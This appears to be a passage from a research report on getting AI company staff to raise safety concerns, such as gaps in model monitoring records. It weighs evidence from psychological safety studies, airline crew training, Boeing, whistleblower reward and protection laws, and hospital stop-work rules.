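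An AI company could test speak-up training on its own staff. Schmutz, Grande and Sax (2022), in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting*, describe a suitable design. Anaesthesia teams treated a manikin twice while a doctor who was in on the experiment deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Between rounds, every team received information about hygiene. Some teams also reflected on what stopped them from speaking up and learned a simple way to do it, so the researchers could separate the effect of that training from that of knowing the rules.

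The company could plant a gap in the monitoring records of a practice launch and record who reports it, much as firms test their own staff with fake phishing emails. It could then give speak-up training to a random half of its engineers and, six months later, plant another gap in a real project with a real deadline, when nobody expects a test.

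## Does culture reform work when rewards stay the same?

An engineer who returns from training to the same team may give up what she learned if her colleagues roll their eyes the first time she tries it. Supporters of culture reform therefore want to change how whole teams behave. Critics expect the change to fade unless the company also changes what it pays and promotes people for. Settling this would require changing the culture of some workplaces, leaving rewards alone and checking what staff did years later, but the available evidence is much less clean than that.

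### Teams in which people feel safe

Much of the research on psychological safety builds on *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), a study of 51 teams at an office furniture maker. Edmondson asked 427 team members about statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". She also asked how often their team sought feedback, discussed differences openly and spoke up to test assumptions. She called these activities learning behaviour, and managers outside the team who received its work rated them separately.

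Teams that felt safer showed much more learning behaviour. The correlation was 0.80 when team members rated both safety and learning, and 0.60 when outside managers rated the learning. The second figure is more convincing, because people who like their team may rate it highly on everything.

Three of the teams produced brochures and other publications for dealers. Outside managers thought all three had about the same support from the company, but one scored 3.9 out of 7 for psychological safety, while the others scored 5.0 and 5.9. The team with 3.9 also scored lowest for learning behaviour. One member said the team leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". The three teams had the same employer and general task, so the comparison supports the cultural explanation.

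The study as a whole is less helpful about rewards. Teams with more company support felt safer (a correlation of 0.70), but one of the five questions used to measure support was whether excellent work is rewarded. Edmondson was not trying to separate culture from rewards, and her figures can't be used to do so. She also surveyed people only once, so it is unclear whether they spoke up because they felt safe or came to feel safe after speaking up without being punished.

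Later research mostly has the same weakness. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Eight of the samples measured voice, meaning suggestions for improving how people work, and its average correlation with psychological safety was 0.31. In a company where half the staff feel safe and half speak up, this would mean that about two thirds of those who feel safe speak up, compared with one third of the rest. That difference is larger than the one for moral identity. But suggesting an improvement is easier than asking the head of a launch to wait.

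Only 13 percent of the correlations that Frazier and colleagues collected drew on different sources, such as an employee's rating of safety and a supervisor's rating of behaviour. Correlations were 27 percent higher when the same people answered all the questions at once than when the data came from different sources at different times. The correlation with job performance fell from 0.40 to 0.07 when researchers used objective measures.

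None of this shows that a company can create psychological safety on purpose. People feel safer when they get on well with their leader and understand their role, but a company cannot order anyone to trust a manager. Frazier and colleagues leave open which conditions are enough to produce psychological safety, and O'Donovan and McAuliffe found little research on how to produce it in hospitals.

Teams can change. At the furniture company, a member of the Stain Team, a production team, recalled that two years earlier people had blamed each other and tried to make themselves look better. Now the team thanked colleagues who pointed out drips on a part, and fixed the problem. But the team had also changed its leader and structure during that time, so nobody can tell what caused the improvement.

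Feeling safe does not always lead people to do the right thing. Frazier and colleagues cite an experiment by Pearsall and Ellis in which psychologically safe teams were more likely to cheat if their members judged actions mainly by results. Feeling safe may therefore make staff more willing to suggest turning off monitoring, as well as more willing to question a launch.

### Values on the company website

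Many companies begin a culture reform by announcing their values, which costs little. In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales tested whether such announcements matter by looking at the websites of the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 share index. Most of the companies advertised values such as innovation, integrity and respect, but companies that advertised a value performed no better than those that didn't.

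The three economists also had surveys in which employees said whether their managers were honest and ethical, and whether managers' actions matched their words. Companies whose employees rated managers highly had better business results. This could be because integrity is good for business, or because people at a thriving company think more kindly of its managers. The study doesn't show that staff at these companies raised more safety concerns, but it does show that outsiders can learn more about a company's culture from its employees than from its website.

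Sociologists call a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice "decoupling". John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, arguing that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures from affecting everyday work. This can happen without anyone lying. An executive who writes "safety comes first" may mean it, while a manager three levels below her has a launch in a few days and no spare computing time.

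Ethics tools can widen this gap if they don't help staff act on the problems they find. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) analysed 27 toolkits for ethical AI development, including software, documents and group activities. The toolkits largely treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff, although many also recommended involving a wider range of people. They included little guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation. An engineer could follow one of these toolkits correctly, find a serious fault, and not know what to do when her manager says there is no time to fix it, and her company could still truthfully report that its engineers use an ethics toolkit.

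### How airline crews learned to speak up

Aviation is arguably the best example of an industry that changed a culture of silence. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while they dealt with a landing-gear fault. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people on board. Investigators blamed the captain for not keeping track of the fuel. They also thought his two colleagues in the cockpit had either not understood the danger or not made it clear to him.

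United introduced a training programme in 1981 that became known as crew resource management. Captains learned to invite objections and listen to them, and junior crew learned to state a danger plainly and persist if the captain ignored it. Other airlines followed, and by the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required US airlines to provide such training.

In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of the training and found that it generally improved crews' knowledge and behaviour, but they could not establish whether it had made flying safer. Airline accidents are so rare that one airline's record is weak evidence of whether a course worked. Flying became much safer over these decades, but aircraft also gained better warning systems for terrain and collisions.

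The rules changed as well. From 1981 the FAA banned non-essential tasks and conversation in the cockpit during take-off, landing and other critical phases of flight. Airlines standardised what crew members must call out to one another, and some began testing crews on teamwork as well as flying skill. Pilots could also get limited immunity for reporting certain mistakes they had made. A first officer who challenged a captain in 1995 was therefore supported by official procedures as well as a friendlier atmosphere.

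She also had less to lose than most junior staff. Pay and promotion at large American airlines depend mainly on seniority, so a first officer does not need a captain's favour to be promoted. They may also both die if the captain is wrong about the fuel. Crew resource management did not change the basic pay system, but that system penalised pilots for speaking up much less than a technology company can penalise an engineer. The programme is good evidence that culture reform can change behaviour when rewards do not discourage the change.

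Even then, the change had to be maintained. In 1999 Robert Helmreich, Ashleigh Merritt and John Wilhelm reported that pilots' acceptance of the basic ideas had slipped over time, despite refresher courses. They listed examiners who did not reinforce the training and weak support from management among the likely reasons.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Boeing is a harder case, because an inspector who stops an aircraft from leaving the factory delays a payment to the company. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing then created a safety committee on its board, had engineers report to the chief engineer instead of business managers, and encouraged staff to use a reporting channel called Speak Up.

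At the request of Congress, the FAA convened an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel reviewed thousands of pages of documents, interviewed more than 250 people, and reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior management and other staff on safety culture. People it interviewed doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had plenty of safety policies, but many employees found them confusing.

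Some Boeing employees check designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing changed who managed them, which made it harder for other managers to interfere with their work or punish them. But five years after the second crash, the panel thought that retaliation was still possible, particularly through their salaries and their ranking for furloughs.

A month before the panel reported, the cover over an unused door opening had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. In March 2024 Boeing changed the annual bonus for non-union staff, three quarters of which had depended on financial results. In the commercial aircraft business, safety and quality would now determine 60 percent of it.

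Boeing said Speak Up reports in the first two months of 2024 were more than 500 percent higher than a year earlier, and took this as a sign that staff were less afraid. Staff could equally have reported more because they had found more faults or were shocked by the accident. The increase came before the new bonuses, so the bonuses cannot explain it.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague working on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had judged non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing some of its own safety certificates that month, and in October it raised the limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 42.

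Boeing tried to reform its culture for about five years while bonuses still depended mainly on financial results, and fear of retaliation persisted. Supporters of the incentives explanation can fairly cite this as evidence, but supporters of culture reform can reply that Boeing carried out the reform badly, so the case does not show what a well-run programme could do. Boeing's later improvement does not settle the disagreement, because the company changed its bonuses at about the same time as it got a new chief executive, closer inspection and a limit on production.

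### What product managers reported

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2026), a study of product managers, comes closest to comparing these conditions in AI work. Product managers decide what a product team works on and when, and engineers often see them as the people they must persuade. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related roles, mostly in the United States and Britain. All of them used generative AI in their work or built it into products.

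The interviewees didn't see themselves as powerful. They saw their job as upholding standards set by senior managers, and some assumed other teams had already dealt with safety. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". If engineers wait for a product manager to decide, and the product manager relies on executives and specialist teams, the problem may go unexamined. Another interviewee worried that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

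In the survey, 77 percent said a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team. Only 17 percent said they were unclear about expectations or how the subject related to their role, so the 77 percent figure does not measure how many people did not know who was responsible. Lack of resources or tools came second, at 46 percent, and 37 percent named a lack of incentives.

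These figures need some caution because the published table also has 27 percent of respondents (83 people) reporting no challenges at all. Together with the 232 who reported a lack of clarity, that makes 315 people, but only 303 took part. Either at least 12 people contradicted themselves or the table contains a mistake.

The researchers then looked at eight practices, including audits, bias testing and protecting private data. They compared how common each practice was among people in organisations with and without four things: leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI, written principles, a policy on generative AI, and clear incentives to use it responsibly. They adjusted for organisation size and industry, and reported the results as odds ratios.

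The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20 percent of people run audits, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference and a ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high in the first group.

| Condition | Lowest odds ratio | Highest odds ratio | Practices with a statistically significant link |
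|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 | 4.42 | 8 of 8 |
| Principles | 1.83 (protecting data privacy) | 7.06 (taking ethics training) | 8 of 8 |
| Policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) | 8 of 8 |
| Clear incentives | 1.55 | 4.14 | 6 of 8 |

The largest odds ratio, 14.44, is for adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to the paper's summary, leadership commitment and principles make some practices "up to fourteen times more likely", but in the paper's table that figure is for policies. An odds ratio of 14 also doesn't mean that something is 14 times as likely. If 5 percent of people without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that 43 percent of people with a policy did, which is less than nine times the share. Only 43 people in the survey said they did such testing,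 so the estimate is probably imprecise.

Incentives were not the strongest predictor, which counts against the view that only rewards matter. Many people protected private data or documented their models whether or not anyone rewarded them. These practices take little effort and rarely delay a launch. Incentives were most strongly linked to practices that need a team and substantial resources, such as audits. Repeating a third of the test runs before a launch would be much more like an audit than like reading a privacy policy.

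Respondents also reported only whether there were clear incentives for using AI responsibly, not how strongly their company rewarded speed. Two people could both report clear incentives even if one had a large bonus for shipping and the other had none. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that difference would matter a great deal. The list of practices did not include raising a concern or delaying a product, so the survey provides no direct evidence about either.

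### Why the survey cannot settle the matter

The survey questioned people at one point in time, and the same person reported both the conditions and the practices. A company may start auditing because it has a policy, or write a policy because its staff already run audits. Some links are also nearly automatic. An organisation that publishes principles may well offer a course on them, which would help explain why principles and training go together.

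People also differ in how much they notice. Suppose 200 people work at companies with the same policy, and the policy has no effect. Half of them are attentive. Of these, 80 percent know about the policy, and 60 percent run audits because they are careful. Of the inattentive half, 20 percent know about the policy and 20 percent run audits.

| What they say about the policy | Attentive staff | Inattentive staff | Number who run audits |
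|---|---|---|---|
| "We have one" | 80 | 20 | 48 + 4 = 52 of 100 |
| Do not report one | 20 | 80 | 12 + 16 = 28 of 100 |

The odds ratio is (52 ÷ 48) ÷ (28 ÷ 72), or about 2.8. That is higher than some of the survey's results for policies, even though the policy in the example has no effect.

Most respondents also did very different work from staff at a frontier AI company. Only about half described themselves as product managers, and respondents worked in industries such as retail, manufacturing and finance. Someone who used a chatbot to write marketing copy could qualify for the survey, even though she had no AI model whose release she could delay. The interviewees were closer to the technology industry, but they may have cared more about the subject than most, because a large technology company helped recruit some of them and others came through personal recommendations. Google funded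 the research.

### Bringing policy and practice back together

Sociologists call the reverse of decoupling "recoupling". Smith and colleagues report that, in earlier research, recoupling typically required either outside pressure, such as regulation, audits or public scrutiny, or commitment from senior management. They think either should ideally lead to internal incentives that give people a reason to comply.

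Leadership commitment is therefore hard to classify as a matter of either culture or rewards. One product manager emphasised culture, saying that leaders set the tone and free others to voice their worries. Another wanted management to tell employees "this is how you'll be measured", which is a matter of rewards. When a chief executive says that safety matters, staff may speak more freely because they share the value, or because they expect her to promote people who act on it. If she then promotes someone who ignored safety, staff will judge her priorities by that promotion rather than by what she said.

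Culture can also change practice through the way a company makes decisions. Smith and colleagues cite a 2022 study of German AI start-ups by Sloane and Zakrzewski, which found that ethical practices took hold where people treated them as both an individual and a collective responsibility. The start-ups drew on the group decision-making common in German companies, so staff already had a recognised way to take part in decisions. A company elsewhere could not copy that just by adopting the same values.

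A more modest method is to build the policy into a task that people must finish anyway. One product manager described a tool that records where each piece of data came from and under what terms. Once someone approves the data, a reference number goes into the product's record, where security or compliance staff can check it. The engineer's company could do the same with monitoring by having a launch form show the share of runs with records, so that nobody would need courage to mention the gap.

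Enforcing a policy that people have long ignored can be unpleasant. In 2010, Tim Hallett described an American elementary school where a new principal began holding teachers to accountability rules that had previously made little difference in the classroom. Teachers used to running their own lessons were distressed, and the school went through a long period of turmoil. A company that suddenly enforced its written testing standard might also face a revolt from good engineers, especially if their bonuses still depended on the old schedule. The engineers could achieve perfect compliance on paper by redefining what counts as a monitored run, while the model remained as unmonitored as before.

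## Do rewards and protections make people act?

If engineers would falsify monitoring figures to protect a bonus, the company could try rewarding people who report problems instead. It could also make reporting less risky or let staff stop the work themselves. In the earlier worked example, protection and the authority to stop work did more than training to make an engineer speak up, but that example used invented numbers. Most of the real evidence comes from fraud cases, factories, aircraft and hospitals.

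### Paying people who report

Congress passed the False Claims Act, the oldest American reward scheme, in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986. Someone who knows that a company is defrauding the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and, if the case succeeds, keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered.

The law rewards staff only for reporting fraud against the government, so they can expect a reward in some industries and not in others. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) used this difference to test whether money matters. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using news reports to identify who first revealed each one. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14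 percent in other industries.

Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, but Dyck and colleagues found that neither heavy regulation nor flatter hierarchies explained the gap. Their detailed analysis of employees covers only 27 cases across all industries, though, so the health-care figure is based on only a few people. The percentages also cover only frauds that came to light, so they cannot show how many employees saw a fraud and kept quiet.

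*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) has a better comparison. Between 1994 and 2007, three rulings by American federal appeals courts raised what whistleblowers could expect to earn under the False Claims Act. One let whistleblowers claim more than they had alleged in their first complaint. Each ruling bound only the district courts in that appeals court's region, so the paper could use 5,138 lawsuits to compare those courts, before and after the rulings, with courts elsewhere.

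Courts in the affected regions received 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases that ended in a settlement rose by about 3 percent. If larger rewards had mainly attracted people with nothing to report, that share should have fallen.

The effect is small in absolute terms. The average district court received fewer than three of these lawsuits a year, so a 6.9 percent increase is roughly one more every four or five years. But the rewards were already large before the rulings, so the study measures the effect of increasing a large reward. Introducing a reward where none existed might have a larger effect.

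Whistleblowers who sue also take a financial risk. Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000, based on an 18.5 percent chance of a settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 percent share for the whistleblower. That would cover about 21 years of lost income, which they estimate at up to $6,500 a year. But more than four in five lawsuits bring the whistleblower nothing, and those who win wait four years on average.

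The estimate of lost income may also be too low. The researchers inferred each person's income from the typical income in her neighbourhood, so someone who lost half her salary but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing.

Rewarding whistleblowers can prevent fraud as well as expose it. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis estimates that $1.9 billion of whistleblower settlements saved Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, nearly $19 billion by deterring other fraud. He studied successful lawsuits, though, so the average lawsuit probably saves much less.

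The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has run a similar programme since 2010, paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases. Tips rose from about 3,000 in 2012 to more than 18,000 in 2023, but the programme also became much better known, so it is unclear how much of the growth was due to the rewards. In 2022, Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies that already faced them under state laws. They estimated that the SEC programme had reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent at the newly exposed companies. Their estimate depends on how well they inferred undetected fraud, which cannot be observed directly.

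Both programmes pay a share of the money a wrongdoer has to pay. The engineer with the missing monitoring records wants to prevent harm, and if the company repeats the tests and fixes the model, there will be no fine for her to share. A government could pay her a fixed sum instead, but somebody would have to decide how much a prevented accident was worth.

### When money displaces duty

When day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. Paying people to report safety problems could similarly make them stop thinking of reporting as a duty, an effect economists call crowding out.

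In 2010, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested how legal incentives affect reporting, using experimental surveys of more than 2,000 American employees. Participants read about illegal conduct at work and said how they would respond under rules that offered money, offered protection or imposed a duty to report. When people found the conduct morally offensive, a reward added little and sometimes reduced their willingness to report. Money helped more when people did not feel strongly about the offence.

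This suggests that rewards are better at getting people to report mundane wrongdoing, such as a false invoice, than a danger to life. But the participants were predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly. They may also have wanted to appear willing to report without being paid.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo ran a laboratory experiment (*Motivating Whistleblowers*) in which participants could earn real money by reporting a manager whose lawbreaking benefited the firm at the public's expense. The rewards made reporting more likely and did not substantially weaken the influence of other people's approval or disapproval. Participants had no career at risk and knew the firm was fictional, but their choices had financial consequences, so the experiment is better evidence on the effect of rewards than a survey of intentions.

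The two studies suggest that crowding out is real but avoidable, and that it is most likely when the reward is small and the thing reported is shocking. The lawsuits are consistent with this, since more were filed when rewards rose. But a False Claims Act reward can be worth many years' salary, so the lawsuits are weak evidence of what a $2,000 bonus would do.

Employers can pay bonuses only for concerns that prove correct. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) describes an interviewee's former company, which invited staff to report potential failures and paid a bonus if the failure later occurred. This discourages people from reporting trivial problems, such as every blank column they find. But if the company acts on a warning and prevents the failure, the employee gets nothing, so an employee whose warning is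 correct earns more if managers ignore it. Paying for warnings that an independent reviewer finds well-founded would avoid this problem.

### A softer landing

A government can reduce what people lose by reporting, instead of paying them to report. US states set their own unemployment benefits, and some have raised them sharply. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used these increases to test whether people complain more when losing a job costs them less. The increases were not rewards for complaining, because people who kept quiet could claim the same benefits if they lost their jobs.

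When benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Violations and penalties rose too, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear of dismissal had been keeping workers quiet.

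States that raise benefits may differ from other states in ways that also affect complaints. Generous benefits could also have made workers or managers more careless, so there was more to complain about. The researchers tested the second possibility and rejected it.

*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, an abstract of the same research, estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9 percent if a law completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs. No state has done this, so the figure is extrapolated from smaller changes.

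Even if the estimate of a 36.9 percent increase in complaints is right, most workers who don't complain to the regulator still wouldn't. If 20 of every 100 workers who see a danger complain, the increase would bring the number to about 27, leaving 73 who don't. Some of those 73 would have persuaded their employer to fix the problem. Others might fear losing a promotion or their colleagues' friendship, or doubt that a complaint would achieve anything.

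That kind of doubt is easier to change than job security. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025), a preliminary paper, studied 554 press releases in which OSHA named a company that had broken safety rules. OSHA issued a release only if the penalty was above a threshold, so the researchers could compare places where a violation had led to publicity with places in the same state where one had not.

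After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15 percent. OSHA then carried out more inspections and found more violations, and injuries fell over the following two years. Nobody had received a reward or a new legal right. Workers had apparently learned from the press releases that they could report dangers and that the regulator might act.

The increase amounted to less than one extra tip per press release and disappeared after about six months. It was concentrated in states where more workers belonged to unions. Heese and Leonelli think this is because unions reduce the fear of retaliation, although strongly unionised states differ from others in many ways. If they are right, telling workers where to report works mainly when those workers already feel fairly safe from retaliation.

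### Protection that exists on paper

Most governments that want to protect whistleblowers ban retaliation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned it against American staff who reported certain kinds of corporate fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection affected who revealed frauds. Their data ended in 2004, when employees had had little time to learn about the law.

Employees may also have noticed how rarely such laws help. Heese and Leonelli cite a review of 677 retaliation complaints, of which only 2 percent ended in a ruling for the employee. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, workers filed 1,744 complaints with OSHA alleging retaliation over the virus. OSHA opened investigations into only one in five, according to *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints*, a report by the American workers' rights group NELP. Some of these complaints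 were probably unfounded, and others may have been settled privately. But an employee deciding whether to speak up can reasonably conclude that she shouldn't rely on winning.

The European Union's 2019 directive tries to make it easier for whistleblowers to win retaliation cases. If an employee suffers after making a report, the law presumes that her employer was retaliating (Bigus and Momsen, *Whistleblowing*, 2023). The employer, which usually has the documents, has to show otherwise. Organisations with 50 or more employees must also provide a confidential channel for reports.

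Employers' own promises may do less. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which explicit assurances that whistleblowers would not suffer retaliation had the opposite of the intended effect. One explanation is that such promises remind people of the risk. An employee who had never thought she could lose her job for asking about a log may start to worry when she reads that the company won't dismiss her. This is a single experiment, and promises may work better when an employer has visibly protected someone.

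### Immunity for pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, was meant to share such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and dangers to NASA, which removes their names before passing the information on. NASA cannot fine anyone or take away a licence. The FAA, which can do both, started its own scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to their regulator, so it handed the collection of reports to NASA.

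Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will not normally fine a pilot or suspend her licence as long as she reported the violation within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional and must not involve a crime or an accident, and she must have had no other proven violation in the previous five years.

The system has collected more than two million reports, but this doesn't show how many people would have reported without immunity. A pilot who thinks a controller noticed her mistake has the most to gain from immunity, so the reports may over-represent mistakes the authorities would have discovered anyway.

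A 2001 change in Danish law gives a clearer comparison. It made reports of aviation incidents confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and about 980 in the year after. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose only from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase came from less serious events. The law also made reporting compulsory, which must explain part of the increase, but controllers could easily have kept quiet about many of the events they reported.

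Immunity would help the engineer indirectly. Whoever switched off the monitor knows better than she does which runs this affected, and could report the mistake himself if he didn't expect punishment. She would also find it easier to ask about the missing records if the answer could not get a colleague dismissed.

### The right to stop work

In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company gave them written reprimands. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the federal rule that protects workers who refuse such tasks.

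The rule protects a worker who refuses a task only if she reasonably fears it could kill or seriously injure her, has no safer alternative, and cannot wait for an inspector. It does not protect an engineer who worries that a model will harm strangers, because she is in no physical danger herself.

Many companies in dangerous industries go further and let any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. The hypothetical engineer seems to lack this stop-work authority, but workers who have it often don't use it, even when the danger is severe.

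Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop work. On 20 April 2010 they got puzzling results from a pressure test of the well, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. In a confidential survey a few weeks earlier, according to the *New York Times*, only about half of the workers interviewed said they could report a risky situation without reprisal. But fear may not be the main reason they carried on, because people who believe a worrying result has been explained have no reason to stop.

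A 2018 study of stop-work authority by Weber and colleagues takes its title from a worker's remark, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done". Someone who stops a job holds everyone up, and if she was right, nobody sees the accident she prevented. She also has to decide for herself what counts as unsafe, usually with incomplete information and while others wait.

Hospitals have made the decision easier by defining in advance when to stop a procedure. In the mid-2000s, intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short checklist for inserting a tube into a large vein, which can cause a deadly infection if not done cleanly. Except in an emergency, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that, across 103 of these units, infections fell from an average of 7.7 to 1.4 for every 1,000 days that a tube was in place, within 18 months.

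A nurse in this position has a much easier task than a rig worker with an odd pressure reading. The hospital has already agreed that unwashed hands are a reason to stop, so she only has to point out that the doctor has not washed his, without proving that this patient would have become infected.

The Michigan units introduced training, new equipment and regular feedback on infections at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the nurses' authority contributed. The programme also had no control group. Infections also fell when English hospitals tried a similar programme, but probably as part of a wider improvement already under way.

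### How often the reforms backfire

#### Bonuses for low injury rates

Some employers give a team a bonus or a prize if nobody reports an injury for a month. The team can earn it by working safely or by persuading an injured colleague not to report the injury. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 22 percent of American manufacturers had schemes that rewarded low injury rates.

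Evidence that such bonuses suppress reports is weak. The office found only two studies of whether incentive schemes and related policies affected reporting, and neither found a link, although experts and industry officials suspected one. In 2013 Hester Lipscomb and colleagues published a survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters in the United States. More than 30 percent said that workers at their site rarely or almost never reported injuries. Reporting was 50 percent less common where employers disciplined people for getting hurt, but the survey found little connection between reporting and safety bonuses. It relied on the apprentices' own accounts at one point in time.

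Bonuses tied to injury rates can mislead a company even if everyone reports honestly. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, described 2010 as its best year for safety and paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. Its injury statistics improved in the year that 11 people died on the rig because minor injuries, which are much more common than disasters, largely determine those statistics.

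#### False and opportunistic claims

Critics of rewards expect them to attract people with weak cases, and critics of protection expect it to attract poor performers who hope that a complaint will make them hard to dismiss. Fewer than 30 percent of the False Claims Act lawsuits ended in a settlement. Dey and colleagues take this to mean that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. Those that lacked only evidence may have come from employees who were right about a fraud but could not prove it.

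Larger rewards did not make this worse. The share of lawsuits that settled went up when rewards rose. Dyck and colleagues also found a smaller share of frivolous suits in health care than in other industries, but they counted shareholder lawsuits, so this is only indirect evidence about employees.

A few people can still create a lot of work for a regulator. Two individuals submitted more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 whistleblower tips that the SEC received in its 2024 financial year. Protection can also attract false claims. In a laboratory experiment, protecting anyone who claimed to believe that wrongdoing had occurred increased both truthful and false reports. The false reports made investigators less willing to look into any report. Requiring some evidence reduced the problem.

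#### Going straight to the authorities

Employers also worry that a reward will tempt staff to report to the government before giving the company a chance to fix the problem. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), published by the Institute for Legal Reform, an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, would limit a whistleblower's share to 10 percent if she sued without first using her employer's reporting system.

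Dey and colleagues found no evidence that higher rewards reduced the share of whistleblowers who reported internally first. Their estimate was precise enough to make a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. At least 54 percent of the employees in their sample had reported internally first, as had about three quarters of those who received SEC awards. These figures leave out everyone whose employer fixed the problem, since they had no reason to sue.

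The employees who first raised the issue with their employer said that the company ignored it in 60 percent of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent. They were suing these companies, so they are not neutral witnesses. But if their accounts are even roughly accurate, a company could keep more complaints internal by investigating them than by lobbying for smaller rewards.

Badly designed protection may be a stronger reason to report outside the company. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the law that created the SEC programme protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells only their manager has to rely on older, weaker laws. The SEC tries to offset this by treating people who report internally as if they had reported to it on the same day, provided they go to the SEC within 120 days.

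### Which reform suits which problem

The best causal evidence is for payment, but it comes from a fairly narrow problem, fraud against the government. The three court rulings show that larger rewards lead to more lawsuits about such fraud, without an obvious fall in the quality of the suits. Fraud leaves invoices as evidence, and its cost is easy to express in dollars. A reward would be much harder to design for a safety concern that may turn out to be unfounded.

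The unemployment-benefit study is the most relevant to staff who stay silent about physical danger. It measured actual safety complaints, which rose when dismissal became less costly. The effect was probably modest, though its size is uncertain. A reform that also protected promotions and convinced people that somebody would act on their complaint might achieve more, but no study has tested that combination.

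Neither reform would have helped the two OpenAI employees whose executives answered their warning and went ahead with the tests. Somebody needed the power to stop those tests, and the evidence for giving staff that power is the weakest of the three reforms. Following the Michigan hospitals' example, a company could set a limit on missing monitoring records well before a launch and give the engineer who maintains the records the authority to enforce it. To test this, the company could introduce the rule for some teams before others and compare how often they launch with records missing.

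## How far the findings apply to AI companies

Missing monitoring records are easy to count, but many other dangers that worry AI staff are harder to measure. Employees in the studies of fraud and factory safety could usually point to a broken law, and they had much less money at stake than an engineer at a frontier AI company.

### Dangers that break no law

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal. Its example is a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. It is unclear whether American law would have protected her, because most protections for private-sector staff cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing.

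The findings about rewards apply poorly to AI companies because a safety problem that breaks no rule leads to no fine that could be shared with the person who reports it. The findings about protection apply better, but only if lawmakers protect people who report dangers as well as those who report crimes.

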